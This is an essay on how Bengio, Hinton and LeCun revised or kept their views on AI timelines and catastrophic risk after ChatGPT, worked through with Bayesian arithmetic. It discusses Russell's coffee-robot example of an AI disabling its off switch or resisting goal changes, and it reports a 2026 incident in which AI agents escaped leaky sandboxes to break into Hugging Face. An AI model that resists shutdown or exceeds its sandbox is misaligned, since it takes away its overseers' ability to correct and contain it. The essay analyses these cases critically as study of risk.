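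His closeness to the problem could also have misled him. Researchers easily overrate how near their own projects are to success, and nobody else could check his unfinished work. Later events support his view that the gap might close soon, but not his expectation about his own project. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* two years later, Bengio (2025) said that the reasoning models of 2024 had broken through barriers that he and others thought were "still many years into the future". His examples were o1 and o3, which came from OpenAI rather than his own project. Even after revising his timeline, he had underestimated how soon the gap would close.

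### The new dates

In the August essay Bengio put human-level AI 5 to 20 years away, with 90% confidence, where he had previously expected decades to centuries. A little earlier, *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, his answers to an imagined sceptic's questions, had given his old range as 20 to 100 years. His new range there was also 5 to 20 years, but for superhuman AI and with 95% confidence. Superhuman AI is harder to build than human-level AI, so he should have expected it later or been less sure of the dates. He seems to have had a rough range in mind and attached a confidence level to it afterwards.

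The only range Bengio is known to have given before ChatGPT was 10 to 100 years, in 2017. Both of his later accounts leave out the near end of that range. His beliefs about timing therefore probably changed less than the essay suggests, since the old and new ranges overlap from 10 to 20 years.

His confidence changed more. In 2018 he told Ford that it was "useless to guess a date because we have no clue", and in 2022 he mocked people who tried. By the middle of 2023 he was 90% or 95% sure that human-level AI would arrive within a particular fifteen-year window. ChatGPT was a good reason to expect it sooner, but it is hard to see how it could have made the date so much more certain. Bengio was not consistent about this window. His FAQ says that superhuman AI might take "many more decades". He should have given that almost no chance if he was 95% sure it would arrive within 20 years.

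In the FAQ, the imagined sceptic objects that researchers who reach the top of one mountain usually find another behind it. Bengio had used this comparison himself in 2017 and 2018, when he credited a version of it to LeCun. He answered "Very true", but said that his concern did not depend on scale being enough. He thought prudence was wiser because billions of dollars were going into the remaining problems, the possible harm was enormous, and nobody had foreseen the recent progress. He still believed that nobody could see the next obstacle, but he now treated this as a reason to take precautions, whereas before ChatGPT it had been his reason for not naming a date. This was a reweighting of an old consideration, and it improved his reasoning, because uncertainty about when a danger will arrive is not a good reason to ignore it.

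### One plus one

Bengio told Obsolete that when his timeline changed it was "like, one plus one equals two". He already believed that nobody knew how to make advanced AI safe, but this had not alarmed him much until he also came to believe that such AI might arrive within five years.

Bengio's FAQ contains a formula that makes the addition more exact, although it multiplies. He asked readers to estimate four probabilities, assuming that governments did not act:

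- A: within ten years, people know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford.
- B: if so, someone deliberately tells such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- C: if so, someone gives it instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: if B or C happens, existing defences prevent a catastrophe.

The probability of catastrophe is then roughly

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

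The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. A reader who gives B 20%, C 40% and D 80% gets 52% for the bracket and a 20% chance that the defences fail. If this reader gives A 5%, the total risk is about 0.5%. If the reader raises A to 50% because of ChatGPT, the total risk rises to about 5%, even though the reader's beliefs about control and misuse haven't changed.

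Misuse was Bengio's oldest worry about AI, and B shows how it became part of his fear of extinction. He told Obsolete that he had realised "more recently" that even if researchers learned to make AI safe, somebody could still choose to build an unsafe one. But he had raised this in the 2019 Facebook debate, asking how anyone could guarantee that "no single human will act stupidly" and unleash dangerous AI. Like Hinton with the baby and its mother, he remembered an old observation as a recent discovery, probably because he had only recently found it compelling.

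Bengio's concern grew gradually during the winter and spring, according to the August essay. When he signed the pause letter at the end of March, he was thinking mostly of people who might use language models against democracy and public safety. He also noticed Auto-GPT, a program that turned a chatbot into an agent that pursued goals on the internet. This was a small piece of new evidence, because it showed how easily anyone could give a language model goals. He then read more about AI safety and reached what he called a critically important conclusion, that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

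This reading helps explain how Bengio went, in eight weeks, from an April statement in which he distanced himself from what others had written about existential risk to signing the extinction statement. Argument had changed his mind about control for a second time. In 2019 he had thought the problem was unsolved but probably solvable, with plenty of time left, and by the summer of 2023 he thought it was still unsolved and now urgent.

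### What he says he felt

Bengio wrote in the essay that he had understood Russell's arguments "intellectually" but had not fully digested what they meant emotionally for him and his career. He kept feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way" from catastrophic outcomes. He thought most researchers want to see themselves as good people doing something useful for society, and that they look for reassuring arguments because it hurts to think their work might be destructive. He added that biases probably still affected his own thinking.

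If Bengio is right that wanting to think well of himself delayed his change of mind, his low concern before 2023 is weaker evidence that the danger was small. But nearly all AI researchers have that wish, including those who never became alarmed, so it can't explain why he changed his mind when he did.

Bengio also wrote that his grandson was very present in his thoughts. The boy was 20 months old in August 2023, so he was born around the end of 2021, shortly before Bengio wrote his calm post about superintelligence. Becoming a grandfather therefore did not by itself make Bengio afraid. The boy was also in danger under Bengio's old timeline, which put human-level AI 20 to 100 years away. If it was equally likely to arrive in any year of that range, a child who lived to 80 had about a 75% chance of seeing it. Bengio could have worked this out in 2022, but he seems to have felt the danger to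 his grandson only when it might come during the boy's childhood.

Bengio's later accounts give feeling a larger role, though in 2024 he still stressed surprise. He wrote in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that most AI researchers, himself included, had not expected ChatGPT's level of ability for decades. This is a stronger claim than the "completely unexpected" of 2023, and his earlier interviews don't mention decades in connection with language. In April 2025 he stressed his family, saying that "love, not fear" made him pivot. He had known some of the safety arguments from books and conversations but "didn't take it seriously" until he thought about his children and grandchild, who might not have a life in 10 or 20 years.

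These accounts conflict less than they seem to. In the 2025 talk, Bengio still mentions ChatGPT first, and the figure of 10 or 20 years makes sense only after his timeline changed. The evidence can explain why he changed his estimate, and his feelings can explain why he then decided to spend the rest of his life on the problem. But in 2023 he told Obsolete that the conclusion followed like arithmetic, while in 2025 he said that love had forced him to go against his previous beliefs. The earlier account deserves more weight because it is closer to the events and fits better with what he had said before them.

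By 2026 his mood had changed again. The Singju Post (2026) summarises a February interview as describing his move from "deep anxiety" to a more optimistic approach, focused on building AI that is "safe by design". The same summary still says that AI could reach human-level planning much sooner than many expect. The idea behind his optimism dates partly from his 2023 FAQ, where he was already "quite confident" that people could build safe superhuman AIs that answered questions but had no goals of their own, although he warned that someone could easily turn one into an agent. By 2025 he had started a nonprofit to develop AIs without goals of their own. Working on a solution seems to have changed how he felt about the danger more than how soon he expected it.

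### What he took from Hinton

Part of Bengio's reasoning came from Hinton. In the August essay, Bengio wrote that it mattered not only when AI would reach human level but also how capable it would then be, and he credited Hinton's Cambridge talk in May with explaining this well. Hinton argued that because digital networks can pool what they learn so quickly, even an AI that used only the principles of human intelligence would automatically become superhuman. Bengio also referred readers to this argument in his FAQ and his 2024 article.

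Bengio had known the main fact behind the argument in Hinton's talk for years. On Voices in AI in 2017, he said that one robot "can only learn so much", while a program on the web could learn from millions or even billions of people because many copies of it could run at once. He concluded only that AI would advance faster in software than in robots. In 2023 he used much the same fact as a reason to expect machines to overtake people, a conclusion that Hinton's talk had given him, or at least made clearer.

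The two men's changes of mind are therefore not independent pieces of evidence. Suppose someone gives serious danger from AI a 10% chance, and thinks such an expert is three times as likely to warn about AI if the danger is serious as if it is not. Hinton's warning should raise the 10% to 25%. Bengio's warning should raise it further, to 50%, if he reached his view entirely independently, but should leave it at 25% if he only repeated what Hinton told him. The right figure lies somewhere between 25% and 50%.

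How independent Bengio's views were of Hinton's depends on the belief. Some of his reasons for expecting machines to surpass people quickly after reaching human level came from Hinton. His doubts about control came mostly from Russell and the safety literature, and he had expressed them in public by 2017. He based his new timeline on his own tests of ChatGPT and his own work on System 2. By his account, he was already impressed by ChatGPT in the winter, before Hinton's public warnings. But both men were looking at the same few language models, so anyone who has already taken those models into account should give less weight to the fact that both were surprised by them.

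## Why language models did not move LeCun

LeCun saw the same language models as Hinton and Bengio and did not become alarmed. His main reasons predate ChatGPT. He thought that language was a small part of intelligence and that progress in it therefore brought human-level AI only a little closer. He also thought that people would keep control of AI whenever it arrived.

### What he expected in 2018

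In the 2018 interview that Packt Publishing printed, Martin Ford asked LeCun whether an AI would ever pass the Turing test. LeCun said one would at some point, but he did not find the test interesting because a machine could pass it by trickery. He called language an "epiphenomenon of intelligence", or side effect, and added that his colleagues who worked on language disagreed vehemently. He gave the example of orangutans, which he considered almost as smart as people. Orangutans build tools and understand their surroundings well but have no language.

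LeCun thought machines lacked what babies learn in their first months by watching, such as that the world has three dimensions, that a hidden object still exists, and that things fall. He called this kind of learning "the main hurdle". A person can learn to drive in about 15 hours, he said, because they can already predict what will happen if they steer towards a cliff. A machine that learned only by trial and error would have to drive off the cliff 10,000 times. He guessed that a breakthrough would take about ten years to arrive and have practical effects. He thought human-level AI might take 50 or 100 years, since other obstacles would probably remain.

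Someone with this view expects a fluent chatbot sooner or later, so they learn little about the hurdle when one arrives. Bengio had told Ford that a computer could hardly get the meaning of words from text alone, so ChatGPT was evidence against him on a point that he cared about and that LeCun had already set aside.

LeCun told Ford he didn't know whether virtual assistants would stop being frustrating before researchers reached human-level AI. ChatGPT showed that they could become useful first, which is roughly what one would expect if language is only a small part of intelligence.

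His views on control and on the speed of AI progress did not depend on language either, so a chatbot's exam scores have almost no bearing on them. He told Ford that the desire to take over the world is correlated with testosterone, not intelligence. He expected engineers to train an AI's values much as parents raise children, and he thought worrying about control already was like worrying about brakes before anyone had invented the engine. He also rejected the idea that AI might go from the level of a rat to far beyond people within months because, he argued, every physical process eventually slows down, if only for lack of resources.

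### The coffee robot

LeCun defended his view of control most fully in a 2019 Facebook argument with Stuart Russell, which Bengio joined. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the exchange. LeCun had posted an article he wrote with the neuroscientist Tony Zador, which argued that intelligence does not create a drive for domination "any more than horns do". A commenter objected that an AI whose goal was to make money on the stock market would resist being shut down, because it could not make money once it was off.

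Russell turned this objection into a small mathematical example. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a person will switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Its best plan is to press the button, even though nobody gave it any hatred, ambition or survival instinct.

A milder version, in which the robot disables its own off switch, shows how the reasoning works. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off before it delivers. If it leaves people alone, it expects 0.9. If it first disables the switch, it is certain to deliver and expects 1. A designer can discourage this with a penalty, c, for disabling the switch, which lowers the second figure to 1 − c. The robot then disables the switch whenever

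1 − c > 0.9, which means whenever c < 0.1

The robot will disable the switch to avoid even a one-in-a-million chance of a shutdown if there is no penalty, but not if the penalty is 0.5.

LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it mattered only in "a fantasy world", where people were clever enough to build a superintelligent machine and foolish enough to give it a moronic goal. He made five replies:

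1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has a reason to protect itself.
2. Designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give such a machine open-ended goals without safeguards.
3. They would also have to be incompetent to leave themselves no way of adding new safeguards later.
4. Even a superintelligent machine is limited by physics and open to attack. A virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one.
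5. A second machine, designed only to neutralise the first, would win every time if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

Some of these arguments are weaker than others. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it may have no reason to disable its off switch, but it would already have done so, and a goal such as making money is never finished. A specialised defender helps only if people notice that they need it and build it in time. LeCun relied most on the safeguards. He compared the coffee robot to a car without brakes, which would certainly kill people but nobody would build.

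### Can designers get the safeguards right?

In the coffee example, the safeguard is easy to design because the designer knows about the switch. But a penalty for disabling the switch doesn't stop the robot from locking the kitchen door or talking the person out of using it. The penalty also has to grow with the value of the task. If the task is worth V and the chance of a shutdown is p, the robot disables the switch whenever the penalty c is less than p × V. With a 10% chance of a shutdown, a penalty of 0.5 is more than enough for coffee worth 1, but a task worth 1,000 needs a penalty above 100.

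Russell answered that designers routinely get objectives wrong. When the AI researcher Francesca Rossi asked why anyone would build machines that did not share human values, he replied, "That's what we are doing, all the time." He named social media software that maximised clicks, a Google photo-labelling program that minimised its total errors without regard to how offensive some were, and fossil fuel companies, which he saw as machines for maximising profit.

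LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, because the company had given the wrong objective to a platform that was not very intelligent but was very powerful, reaching billions of people for hours a day. LeCun saw the same history as a success, because people had noticed bad effects and corrected them. Both descriptions are accurate, but Russell and LeCun disagree about whether people will always get the chance to make the correction.

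By the end, LeCun accepted that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed objective, and concluded that people must be able to update it. He suggested that the remaining disagreement was about the risk of accidentally building a system whose objective was bad, impossible to modify, and pursued with enough power to threaten humanity. He thought this risk was low.

However, the coffee arithmetic applies to updates as well as shutdowns. If there is a 10% chance that someone will change the robot's goal from coffee to tea, a robot that values only coffee again has an expected value of 0.9 if it does nothing, so it has the same reason to interfere. Facebook's ranking software could not interfere because it had no model of its engineers, but a machine intelligent enough to plan around people could. LeCun's history of successful corrections is therefore good evidence about weak systems but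 much poorer evidence about strong ones.

Russell's own remedy was to make the machine unsure of what people want. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 90% chance that fetching the coffee is worth 1, and a 10% chance that it would do harm worth −5, perhaps because a child is in the way. It also expects the person to use the off switch only in the harmful case. If it leaves the switch alone, the expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If it disables the switch, the expected value is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4. So it leaves the switch alone even with no penalty for disabling it, because the person may know something it doesn't. This works only as long as the robot believes people are better judges than it is.

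LeCun's best argument in the debate was that essentially no AI system was autonomous. Engineers trained a system in advance to meet an objective, he wrote, and it then carried out its task without referring to that objective, so it could not find new ways of pursuing it. Nobody had a good design for a machine that could find new ways in the real world, and until someone did, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". That was a respectable reason to give the problem low priority in 2019, but it could hold only until such machines existed.

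LeCun and Russell also seem to have wanted different levels of certainty. Bengio suspected that a 99.9% chance of solving the problem would satisfy LeCun but not Russell. A 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, so Russell's dissatisfaction is understandable even if LeCun's estimate was right.

### The same arguments after ChatGPT

LeCun said much the same things after ChatGPT as before it. In June 2023 he told the BBC that the idea of AI taking over was "a projection of human nature on machines", according to Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown*. This makes the same point as his remark about testosterone, but more politely. TIME's *Yann LeCun* reports that he compared existential fears about AI to an "apocalyptic cult".

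LeCun argued with Bengio on Facebook again in 2023, after calling on the "silent majority" of AI scientists who trusted the technology to speak up. According to VentureBeat, Bengio answered that nobody yet understood how to design powerful AI that was safe, and he compared publishing powerful systems for anyone to use to handing out dangerous weapons. LeCun said that researchers should design AI to be safe instead of imagining catastrophes, that a lot of money was already going into this, and that AI, unlike a weapon, was meant to enhance human intelligence. He had an interest in this answer because he worked for Meta, which gave its models away, but he had held the underlying view for years. Neither man seems to have brought up a new result about what language models could do. They disagreed about what to expect of AI's designers, as LeCun and Russell had in 2019.

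### World models

LeCun wanted a machine with a *world model* in place of language models. In a talk at Brown University (2026), he defined a world model as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the resulting state. A machine can use such a model to plan by predicting where many possible sequences of actions would lead and picking the one that ends closest to its goal.

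LeCun explained why predicting video is harder than predicting text in an interview with James Manyika, a Google executive, published as *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). A language model cannot predict the next word with certainty, but there are few enough words that it can give each one a probability. It is impossible to do the same for every possible video frame. If each of the 30,000 numbers in a small colour picture can take 256 values, the number of possible pictures has more than 72,000 digits. Most of the differences between these pictures, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree, are impossible to predict and not worth predicting.

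LeCun's solution is to predict a summary of the next picture. One network, the encoder, turns each picture into a short description that leaves out unpredictable detail. Another network predicts the next description from the current one. He calls the design a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. The main difficulty is that the encoder can give every picture the same description, which makes prediction easy but useless.

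He had long argued that learning without human labels was the key to progress, and for at least ten years he had worked on making machines learn about the world this way, by predicting video. In the same interview, he admitted that he "did not expect that its success would be primarily" in language, and that he was surprised such simple prediction worked so well for text.

In 2018 LeCun had told Ford that AI would make no significant progress until researchers worked out how to make machines learn by prediction. Language models then learned by prediction and made a great deal of progress, so his general idea had succeeded, though in the domain he thought least important. This gave him some reason to expect human-level AI sooner, because a method that works in one domain is more likely to work in another. But he had spent a decade finding out how badly the obvious version of the method worked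 on video, which gave him some reason to doubt that the success would carry over.

*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta. His new company, AMI Labs, builds world models, and Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts its funding at $1.03 billion. He now has a large financial stake in the claim that language models are a dead end. He made the claim long before he had the stake, so the stake can't explain why he first made it, but it may make the claim harder for him to give up.

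### Whether AI should have goals

By 2026 LeCun and Bengio also disagreed about what to build. Bengio's nonprofit was developing AI that has no goals of its own, while LeCun's planner needs a goal to choose between the futures it predicts.

Both men describe their proposed systems as safe by design. LeCun argues that companies make language models behave by training them further on examples of good answers, but some requests always fall outside those examples, and then, he told Manyika, "you get nonsense". In a talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he asked instead for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". A planner could have safeguard terms in its objective, as he had proposed in 2019, and it would check every plan against them, including plans for situations nobody had foreseen.

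That would be an advantage if the safeguards were right and the world model predicted accurately. But Russell's objection applies to this design more directly than to a chatbot. A machine that searches for the best way to reach a goal will also find gaps in its safeguards, and a better planner will find more of them. In 2019 LeCun's strongest reason for calm was that nobody knew how to build a machine that could devise new ways of pursuing an objective in the real world, and he is now trying to build one. He expects people to stay in charge of such machines ("We will still be their boss," he told Manyika), as a professor directs a team of research students, even if the machines are better at research.

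### How much a four-year-old sees

LeCun's favourite argument against language models compares the amount of text they are trained on with the amount of visual data a small child takes in. In March 2024 he estimated the text at 2 × 10¹³ bytes and the child's visual input by the age of four at 10¹⁵ bytes, fifty times as much. For the visual estimate, he assumed that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

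LeCun has since changed the numbers. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, gives his November 2026 version. A four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in about 115 terabytes of visual data. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or 60 to 90 terabytes. He rounds both totals to 100 terabytes.

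The child's fiftyfold lead has therefore disappeared, partly because the models are trained on more text and partly because LeCun cut his figure for the optic nerve by a factor of ten. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes a version with similar numbers, in which he still says "we're never going to get to human-level intelligence by just training on text". His conclusion did not change with the figures, so it probably rests instead on his belief that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world.

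The comparison has other weaknesses. A child who is born blind receives none of the visual data in LeCun's sum and still grows up as intelligent as other children. The number of bytes is also a poor measure of how much there is to learn, since a minute spent looking at a wall takes up as many bytes as a minute spent watching someone cook. And AI companies no longer train their leading models on text alone, so human-level AI could arrive soon even if LeCun is right that text is not enough.

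### His predictions against the AI of 2026

A better test of LeCun's view is whether the gaps he pointed to are still there.

| LeCun's claim | Year | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that reads scans will change radiologists' jobs, not end them | 2018 | Right so far |
| A model trained on text will never learn that an object moves with the table it stands on | 2022 | Wrong |
| Long answers written one token at a time almost always go wrong | 2023 | Wrong for systems that correct themselves |
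| No AI can reason at length | 2024 | True then, no longer true |
| No AI can plan a series of actions to reach a goal | 2024 | No longer true on computers |
| No machine can learn to drive in 20 hours, or clear a dinner table after one lesson | 2024 | Still true |
| Larger language models alone will not reach human-level AI | 2025 | Open |

LeCun gave the example of the table in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman in January 2022. If someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table, the object moves too. LeCun believed that no text explained this, because it is too obvious to write down, and he predicted that a model trained only on text would never learn it, however powerful. Within about a year, chatbots trained on text were correctly answering questions about such situations.

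The models also handle new versions of his example, such as a cat on a tea trolley, so they have learned something more general than the famous original, which they may have read about. LeCun had underestimated how much about the physical world people reveal in writing without stating it. He chose the example to show what text lacks, so the error was in his theory and not just in a guess. He could fairly reply that describing what happens to the object is much easier than controlling a robot arm that pushes the table, but his prediction was about knowledge.

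In 2023 he offered a mathematical argument as well. Suppose that each token a model writes has a small chance e of taking the answer irreparably off course. The chance that an answer of n tokens is right is then

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens is right about once in 22,000 tries. The model also continues from its own mistakes as if a person had written them, which makes further mistakes more likely. By this argument, language models could never reason at length, and making them larger would only delay the problem.

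The formula is correct, but it assumes that no mistake can be undone. Reasoning models, which companies began releasing in 2024, can spot a wrong step and correct it, much as a student would. If a system catches and repairs 99% of its mistakes, e falls from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, and a 10,000-token answer is right about 90% of the time.

In January 2024, LeCun listed abilities that "no AI systems have today", including understanding the physical world, planning a sequence of actions to reach a goal, and reasoning that takes a long time (quoted in OODA Loop, *Meta's AI Chief Yann LeCun on AGI, Open Source, and AI Risk*). Less than three years later, on 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean,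 a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026).

Gary Marcus, who shares many of LeCun's doubts about language models, points out that Alpöge guided the work for months. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), he argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone and that human-level AI has therefore not arrived. That is a fair point about the system's independence, but the claim that AI cannot reason at length still fails, since no person wrote the 17 million lines of proof.

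LeCun explained such successes in Seoul in October 2026 by saying that language models excel at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, while most information in the real world is much harder to predict, according to IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). This explanation fits poorly with a proof that mathematicians had failed to find since 1859. He is more convincing in the interview with Manyika, where he notes that a computer can run a program or check a proof, so a system can generate many attempts and keep the good ones. He calls this a primitive form of search and says that systems which use it are no longer pure language models.

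There is some truth in that, but it makes his position hard to test. If every improvement turns a language model into something else, then by definition language models will never reach human level, and the claim has no bearing on when AI will reach it. Hinton and Bengio were worried about AI in general, whether or not the system that overtakes people is a pure language model.

LeCun misjudged how hard abstract reasoning would be for machines, but his claims about the physical world have held up better. In an interview quoted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, he asked why systems that can pass exams "can't learn to drive in 20 hours like any 17-year old", or learn in one go to clear the table and fill the dishwasher, as a ten-year-old can. In Seoul he could still say that no company had built a car that drives itself everywhere, or a robot that does a new job without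 training. He was also right about radiologists in 2018, when Hinton was badly wrong.

LeCun told The Wall Street Journal that language models were not as smart as a house cat, TechSpot reports. A cat is still better at judging a jump. But if the danger is that AI will outwit people, then programming, mathematics and persuasion matter more than jumping, and he underestimated language models in those areas.

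### Earlier dates, the same confidence

LeCun's timeline does seem to have changed since he gave Ford a figure of 50 or 100 years. But the "years if not decades" he gave in June 2023 could include 50 years, so the size of the change is uncertain. LeCun has not said what caused it. In the interview with Manyika he gave no date, and said only that machines would certainly match people in all domains one day, after "a few conceptual breakthroughs".

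LeCun still believes as firmly as before that people will keep control of AI, which explains why an earlier date for human-level AI did not alarm him. Suppose he gives people a 99.9% chance of keeping control, the figure Bengio suggested. If the chance of human-level AI within twenty years rises from 10% to 60%, the chance of disaster rises from one in 10,000 to six in 10,000. LeCun could have accepted Hinton's new timeline and still seen no emergency. His calm is therefore weak evidence that language models revealed little about when human-level AI will arrive.

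It was also reasonable for LeCun not to change his view of control because of ChatGPT, which revealed little about whether people could control a superintelligent machine. The thousands of researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2022 and 2023 did not change their view of this either. The fault in LeCun's position was already there in 2019, when Russell gave him a reason to doubt that safeguards would work. LeCun's answer depended on trusting designers to be competent.

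In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI acted on their own initiative to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Asked about this and similar incidents, LeCun said he had "zero concerns" and was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, as Forlini reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). He called the incidents "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and that the sandboxes, the isolated computer systems meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". Many AI laboratories, he said, do not understand the basics of computer security.

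He may well be right about the cause. But Russell used his coffee robot to illustrate this kind of case, in which a machine does exactly what people asked and the results are harmful. In 2019 LeCun said that only stupid or incompetent designers would leave out proper safeguards, and he treated this as a reason not to worry. In 2026 he thinks leading laboratories are incompetent in just this way. He also can no longer say that no AI is autonomous enough for the question to matter.

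A break-in at one company is very far from extinction, and laboratories may build better sandboxes because of it, just as Facebook changed its objectives. LeCun could reasonably conclude that the risk is still small. He has less reason to conclude that it is as small as he thought in 2019, because his estimate assumed that designers would not make this kind of mistake.

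## How far a surprising jump in ability should move a belief

Language models improved faster than most forecasters expected, but a surprise can justify a large change of belief or hardly any. Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out which. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 10%, for example, is odds of 1 to 9. To take in a piece of evidence, a person multiplies:

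posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The householder who heard scratching in his loft started with odds of 1 to 9, multiplied them by ten, and ended at 10 to 9, slightly better than even.

### An example with illustrative numbers

Suppose that in 2022 a researcher gives a probability of 0.10 to the claim that present methods will reach human-level AI within 20 years. She thinks that models as good as ChatGPT and GPT-4 have a 0.6 chance of appearing by early 2023 if the claim is true, and a 0.1 chance if it is false. When the models appear, the likelihood ratio of 6 raises her odds from 1:9 to 6:9, which is a probability of 0.40.

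These numbers are only illustrative, but the prior suits Hinton and Bengio fairly well. In 2018 Hinton gave a range of 10 to 100 years for AI to pass a long Turing test, and in 2017 Bengio gave the same range for human-level AI. If probability is spread evenly over that range, about 11% falls within 20 years of the forecast. The likelihood ratio is much harder to judge, and the size of the update depends heavily on it.

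| Likelihood ratio | Probability of S, starting from 10% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 6 | 40% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 81 | 90% |

Hinton told CBS in March 2023 that human-level AI might take 20 years or less. If he meant that the chance of this was at least 50%, he needed a ratio of 9 or more. Bengio wrote that August that he was 90% confident of human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, which requires a ratio of 81. At that ratio, if the new models had a 60% chance of appearing when human-level AI was near, they had less than a 1% chance when it was far off. That is hard to defend, since researchers could easily have built fluent chatbots and then got stuck for decades. Bengio's confidence still seems too high, even though he didn't have to base it entirely on ChatGPT, since neither man limited his forecast to present methods and Bengio hoped that his own unfinished project would help.

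AI researchers as a group reacted much less. In AI Impacts' surveys, their odds of human-level AI by 2047 rose from about 1:2 in 2022 to even in 2023, as if the year's evidence had a likelihood ratio of 2. This probably understates the total evidence from language models, because the 2022 respondents could already have seen GPT-3 and PaLM.

It is also easy to count the same evidence twice. Minerva, ChatGPT and GPT-4 all came from training large networks on a great deal of text. Once Minerva had shown how well this worked, even someone who thought human-level AI was far off should have expected further progress. The later models should therefore get a much smaller ratio than Minerva. Giving two of these models a ratio of 6 each, as if they were independent results, would take the researcher from 10% to 80%, which is too far.

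### Danger soon and danger ever

The researcher also needs a view about control to get from a belief about timing to a belief about catastrophe. Suppose she puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% if S is true, and at 15% if human-level AI arrives later, because people would have more time to prepare. For simplicity, suppose she is also sure human-level AI will arrive eventually.

| | Before the new models | After |
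|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from S, within about 20 years | 0.10 × 25% = 2.5% | 0.40 × 25% = 10% |
| Catastrophe from later AI | 0.90 × 15% = 13.5% | 0.60 × 15% = 9% |
| Catastrophe at any time | 16% | 19% |

Her estimate of the risk in the next 20 years has quadrupled, but her estimate of the risk over all time has risen by only three percentage points. She previously expected most of the new near-term danger to come later. If she had thought AI equally dangerous whenever it came, the total would not have changed.

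This matters for Hinton, who had said in 2015 that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. If he gave people even odds of keeping control, he already had reason to think there was about a 50% chance that AI would eventually cause a catastrophe, and ChatGPT could hardly have raised that figure. His date of 2070 was a reason to leave the problem to younger people, but not to think humanity was safe. So new evidence about timing can explain why he thought the danger urgent in 2023, but it can't explain why he hadn't thought it serious before.

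A person can follow Bayes' rule and remain unmoved for two reasons. They may think the new models were almost as likely to appear if S was false. If the probabilities are 0.6 if S is true and 0.5 if it is false, the ratio is 1.2, and the researcher's belief in S rises only from 10% to 12%. Or they may accept the new timing but think catastrophe is very unlikely even if S is true, in which case the near-term risk quadruples but is still tiny. LeCun was calm for both reasons. Better chatbots might eventually have changed his mind about what fluent language shows, but they had little bearing on his trust in AI's designers.

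### Today's belief as an average of later ones

Bayes' rule also restricts what a person can expect to believe in future. Before the new models appear, the researcher's probability that they will is 0.10 × 0.6 + 0.90 × 0.1 = 0.15. If they appear, she will give S a probability of 0.40. If they don't, she should become slightly more sceptical, and her probability will fall to 0.04 / 0.85, or about 0.047. The average of her two possible future beliefs, weighted by how likely she is to end up with each, is

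0.15 × 0.40 + 0.85 × 0.047 = 0.10

which is what she believes now. This is always so. If the average were higher than 0.10, she would already have a reason to raise her present belief, and she should not wait for the evidence before doing so.

The rule limits how much a half-expected event can change anyone's mind. An event with a probability of 0.15 can multiply the probability of a belief by at most 1/0.15, or about 6.7. Steinhardt had given roughly a one-in-three chance to a score as high as GPT-4's on MMLU, the test of school and professional subjects. That score could therefore have at most tripled the probability he gave to any claim, including that AI would cause a disaster. People who said both that GPT-4 was right on trend and that it had transformed their view of the danger were probably making a mistake.

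### Carlsmith on predictable alarm

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published *Predictable updating about AI risk* in May 2023, the month Hinton left Google. He described a pattern in which a company releases a better model, people try it, and many who had not worried about AI become much more worried (Carlsmith, 2023). He thought this made sense for anyone the model surprised, but that many people could have predicted AI would keep improving and should have worried earlier.

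In his example, a person is 80% sure that a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". If it is, they would give a 50% chance of catastrophe, and if not, 10%. Their probability today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But GPT-6 is far off and hard to picture, so today they may guess that even a scary GPT-6 would only bring them to 20%, which gives a total of 18%. When the model arrives, they jump to 50%, although they have mainly learned something they were already 80% sure of.

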